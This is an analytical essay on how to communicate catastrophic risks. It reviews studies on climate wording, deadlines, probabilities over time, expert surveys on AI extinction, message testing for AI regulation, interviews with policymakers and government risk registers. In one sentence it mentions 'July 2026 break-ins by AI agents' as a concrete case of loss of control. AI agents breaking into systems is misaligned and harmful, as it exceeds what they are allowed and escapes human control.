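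Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024) asked more than 5,000 Americans how concerned they were about climate change, using one of five terms for each person. "Climate change" and "global warming" produced at least as much concern as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", probably because people knew them better. "Climate justice" produced the least. Goldwert and colleagues (2024) tested ten terms, including "global boiling", in 63 countries and found that none changed people's willingness to act.

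These results match the polling experiments by Yeager and colleagues, in which replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference. Choosing a stronger word will probably do little to change people's minds in the short run. But the results don't rule out that a newspaper's choice of words has an effect over many years, or that declaring an emergency affects the government that declares it.

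### Deadlines

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. Journalists and campaigners soon turned this into "12 years to save the planet".

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy, Hulme and colleagues argue that the damage from climate change grows with each fraction of a degree, with no sudden jump in 2030. When the deadline passes, some people will conclude that the warning was false and others that it is too late to do anything. A government that believes time has run out may also resort to drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, without enough scrutiny.

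The case for deadlines is that vague warnings obscure the harm of delay. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and a new coal plant may run for forty years. People also put off work without a deadline. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid students to proofread three long texts. Students with weekly deadlines found more errors and handed in their work with less delay than those with a single deadline at the end.

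Both sides can be right, because a deadline for action is different from a prediction of when disaster will strike. The students' deadlines applied to tasks they controlled, as did NASA's ten-year target for finding large asteroids and the Montreal Protocol's timetable for cutting CFCs. The IPCC's 2030 figure also began as a target for action, but people came to repeat it as the date of catastrophe. Communicators can reduce the risk of this misreading by explaining what happens if people miss the target. Missing the 2030 target would put 1.5°C out of reach, but 1.6°C of warming would still be better than 1.7°C.

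Evidence from proofreading tasks suggests that several early deadlines work better than a single late one. With a late deadline, such as net zero emissions by 2050, most of the ministers who made the promise will have retired long before it falls due.

### Numbers and time spans

A yearly probability can make a serious risk sound trivial. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people responded to single-trip and lifetime risks of driving, at a time when most Americans did not wear seat belts. The chance of dying on one car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. Over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1 percent and the chance of a disabling injury about 33 percent. Among people who saw the lifetime figures, 39 percent said they would wear a seat belt more often, compared with about 10 percent of those who saw the single-trip figures. Support for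 compulsory protection was also higher among those who saw the lifetime figures, at 78 percent compared with 54 percent. The study did not check whether people went on to wear seat belts more often.

The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes. If the chance of an event is p every year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

| Chance each year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 50 years | Chance in 80 years |
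|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 55% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 91% |

People easily miss how a small yearly risk adds up over decades. A "100-year flood" has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, so a house in its path has a 26 percent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people judged a flood risk more dangerous when they read its probability over 30 years than when they read the equivalent probability for one year.

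A long time span can also mislead. The 50-year figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same, which is a guess for nuclear war and a poor assumption for a new technology. A campaigner who gives the risk from AI per century and the risk from car accidents per year will make AI look worse than the evidence supports. Giving both a yearly and a lifetime figure for every risk avoids most of these problems.

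### Words for probabilities

Many experts prefer to express probabilities in words because numbers sound too precise, but people disagree widely about what the words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that implied, Sherman Kent, who had supervised the report, said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase and found that they had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

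The IPCC defines its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, and "very unlikely" means 10 percent or less. Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that readers still interpreted both phrases as closer to 50 percent than intended, even with the definitions available. Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Without the numbers, readers could overestimate the probability of a "very unlikely" catastrophe and underestimate that of a "very likely" one.

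"Can" and "could" cause a different problem, because a speaker may use them for the most extreme case and listeners may take that case for a realistic prospect. Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018) showed people graphs of climate projections and asked them to complete sentences about how far temperatures or sea levels "can" rise. People tended to choose values at the very top of the range. They also believed that these extreme outcomes had a substantial chance of happening, although the graphs showed they were rare.

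An accurate statement about the upper end of a range can mislead if it leaves out the central estimate. For the new High emissions scenario, Hausfather's central estimate is 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with only a 5 percent chance of exceeding 4.4°C. "Warming could reach 4.4°C by 2100" is accurate but doesn't tell readers how unlikely that is. Expert surveys can be misreported in the same way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction on most versions of the question. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance, so a report could accurately say "up to half of AI researchers" did so and still omit the median.

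A writer can give the middle of a forecast range and both ends in one extra line, and stating uncertainty seems to reduce a forecaster's credibility only slightly. The top of the range still deserves attention because most of the harm may lie there. A writer could describe 4.4°C of warming, for example, as unlikely but bad enough to plan for.

### Extinction or everyday harms

People who campaign for AI regulation disagree about whether to mention extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues they should lead with harms people can already picture. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI. The other two work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank CFG.

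In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, they saw four of the messages and chose which would make them most likely, and which least likely, to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

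The method ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. Nobody in the test signed anything, so the results don't show whether any message would lead to action. With only three messages per theme, a single message can decide a theme's score. The paper reports that this happened to mental health, where one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average. The low score for existential risk could partly reflect poor wording in its three messages.

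The winning theme has a weakness too. In the project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as political, and often assumed it was up to them to retrain. The test also predates the July 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which gave warnings about loss of control a concrete example.

Part of the paper's explanation is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. The evidence from fear appeals supports this only weakly. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and concluded that the data supported none of them. Messages that used the word "death" still influenced people on average, but the effect was about half as large as for other messages when measured on the same day (0.16 against 0.34). Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message without making it backfire. Most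 of those messages were about the reader's own health, and the death of everyone may affect people differently.

The public may also give extinction less weight than campaigners expect. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills most of humanity with one that kills everybody. Most did not think extinction was uniquely bad, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, including all the people who would never live.

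Critics of extinction warnings also argue that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophes and did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

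These two pieces of research are compatible. Warnings of extinction can raise concern about extinction without reducing other worries, yet still be a poor way to get people to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi's result also agrees with the pandemic studies, which found that a new worry doesn't necessarily reduce an old one. But those studies did find competition for attention, and showing people headlines in a survey can't establish whether discussing extinction takes up time that a parliamentary committee would otherwise spend on biased software.

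The Seismic strategy depends on public support for action against everyday harms extending to larger ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives the example of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Anger over those deaths could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. But the paper concedes that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The movement against nuclear testing also lost much of its support once the fallout stopped, which suggests that campaigners who rely on public concern about jobs or children would have to win measures that outlast it.

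### Attitudes, behaviour and time

Most of this research measures what people think or intend within minutes of reading a message. In the fear-appeal review, 194 of the 244 samples with a recorded delay had outcomes measured on the same day, and only 27 had them measured more than two weeks later. The average effects in those 27 were no smaller than in the others, which is mildly encouraging, but they came from different studies of different messages. To show that an effect lasts, researchers have to measure the same people more than once.

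Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) ran a four-wave experiment to test whether news articles about climate science have lasting effects. Americans who read the articles initially had more accurate beliefs and were more likely to want government action. Both effects faded over the following weeks, and more quickly among people who then read sceptical opinion articles. No one has run a comparable experiment over decades, which is how long a warning about nuclear war has to hold people's attention.

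Evidence on behaviour is even scarcer. A 2024 review of 54 articles, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared people shown a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal to people shown one without, and found no difference in uptake. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that telling people their carbon footprint also did not change what they did, although large environmental organisations promote the technique.

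Experts' intuitions about which interventions work are a poor substitute for testing them. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results of the 63-country experiment. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support more accurately, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting.

Personal behaviour matters less for catastrophic risks than for health. A citizen can't prevent an engineered pandemic by changing their habits, so the useful actions are political, such as voting, donating or writing to a representative. The 63-country experiment did not measure any of these actions. Its closest measure was policy support, which rose by less than three points.

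### What officials say about catastrophic risk

Officials already hear plenty of warnings. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. The interviewees included civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups.

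The interviewees already believed that governments were unprepared. In early 2020, a UN specialist in health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several expected serious change only after a disaster. But when future threats came up, many quickly moved on to what their own office could do next, and some distrusted sweeping plans for new institutions. One AI policymaker said it was hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms.

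Interviewees described several obstacles that a frightening message would not remove. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. International civil servants respond to the news, to their member states and to rival agencies. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can think only about the next thing.

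Vocabulary was another obstacle. When a health ministry asks the treasury for money for "preparedness", the treasury will ask "what's the return on that investment?", and budget officials have no standard definition of preparedness to answer with. Interviewees disagreed about the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One thought it scared senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds closer to what risk managers already do. Another hoped that within a few years he could say "global catastrophic risk" to a general without sounding like "a doomsday prepper".

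Some interviewees believed that individuals could achieve a lot by getting involved before politicians had taken sides. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which secured significant funding for research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. Voters probably did not notice the change, and he said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

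Sixteen interviewees can't represent policymakers in general, and Nathan and Hyams don't claim that they do. Recruiting through trusted contacts and recommendations probably favoured people who take these risks seriously. People also tend to remember when their influence worked. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, so the phrase "existential risk" may sound less strange to a minister now.

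### The insurance argument

One way to answer the treasury's question is to compare prevention with insurance. A family insures its house against fire although the house will probably never burn down. Suppose the house is worth $300,000 and the chance of losing it is 1 in 1,000 each year. The expected loss is $300 a year, but many families would pay $400 for insurance, because losing the house would ruin them and paying the premium would not.

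The insurance argument is politically attractive because it doesn't require agreement about how likely the disaster is. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, later used it to explain the administration's support for the Montreal Protocol. He said the administration asked people who doubted that CFCs were harming the ozone layer to admit they might be wrong and join in taking out an insurance policy, instead of trying to defeat them.

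The comparison is loose, however. Fire insurance pays for a new house and does nothing to stop the fire. After a nuclear war there would be nobody to pay the claim, so spending on catastrophic risks is more like buying a smoke alarm. A government should therefore ask how much the spending reduces the danger. If a programme lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp and the disaster would cost L, the programme is worth its yearly cost C when

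C < Δp × L

Suppose a severe pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A programme that cut the chance by a tenth, to 1.8 percent, would be worth up to 0.002 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion a year. That is about twice the outside funding that the WHO and the World Bank said poorer countries needed to prepare. A government that is averse to ruin should be willing to pay more than $20 billion.

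Those inputs are illustrative, and in practice Δp is the hardest to estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but no comparable data exist for the loss of a civilisation. The argument can also justify spending on any disaster anyone can imagine, since a large enough L outweighs even a tiny probability. To use it honestly, a communicator has to give reasons to think that the danger is real and that the programme would reduce it.

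### Reasonable worst cases

Some governments regularly report on such risks. Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a secret assessment, describes dozens of possible emergencies and places each on a grid of likelihood and impact. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely variations, and estimate how likely it is. Hospitals, councils and power companies then plan for that scenario.

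The public can easily mistake a reasonable worst case for a forecast. In July 2009 the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. The government cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. In the end 457 people died. Planners had used the 65,000 figure to prepare hospitals, which was reasonable in July, but it must have looked like a failed prediction to most readers.

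Planning for a single worst case can also leave a country unprepared for a different disaster. In its 2017 risk register, the British government estimated that pandemic influenza could kill up to 750,000 people, but that any other new infectious disease would kill at most 100. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of one.

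The method behind the UK's National Risk Register tends to exclude or understate the catastrophes with the longest horizons. The register assesses a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which by definition leaves out the most extreme cases. In the 2023 edition, officials estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years. A disaster with a 0.1 percent chance each year has about a 0.5 percent chance over five years, which put it in the second lowest of five likelihood bands, but about an 8 percent chance over an 80-year life. That edition also classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge for other parts of government to handle, and did not plot it on the grid of likelihood and impact.

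Risk assessments can cover a longer period. A 2022 US law requires the government to collect expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of how likely the events are and how bad they would be.

### Giving an official something to decide

The usefulness of a warning to an official depends on what decision it allows.

| What the official receives | What the official can decide |
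|---|---|
| A statement that a catastrophe is possible | Whether to ask for more research |
| A probability with a time span | How the risk ranks against others |
| A worst case with quantities, such as patients per week | How many beds, staff or doses to have ready |
| A proposal with a cost and an expected reduction in risk | Whether to pay for it |
| A threshold and an action agreed in advance | When to act |

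Campaigners often provide the first of these and hope it will achieve what the fourth does. The interviews suggest this fails because an official who fully accepts the danger may still have nothing to present to the treasury.

In the best experiment on how officials use research, Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, those mayors' towns were about 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters. Few studies of public messages measure behaviour over such a long period. But the letters were cheap and brought in money. Preventing a pandemic costs money for years, and voters rarely see the result, so a briefing alone would probably achieve less.

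Asteroid specialists have made the most use of thresholds for issuing warnings. An international network of astronomers issues a formal warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4, large enough to devastate a city, passed that threshold for a possible impact in December 2032. The network issued its warning, and observatories, including the James Webb Space Telescope, scheduled time to track the asteroid. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1 percent in February and fell almost to zero within a week, as new observations narrowed down the asteroid's path.

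Astronomers had agreed years earlier that a 1 percent chance of an asteroid impact was enough to raise the alarm, so nobody had to argue about the threshold. When newspapers reported that the odds were rising, astronomers had already explained that they would probably rise before they fell. Astronomers could do both because they can calculate an asteroid's orbit. For nuclear war or AI, the probability is in dispute, so a threshold would have to use something people can measure, such as the number of missiles on alert or the tasks an AI system can complete alone.
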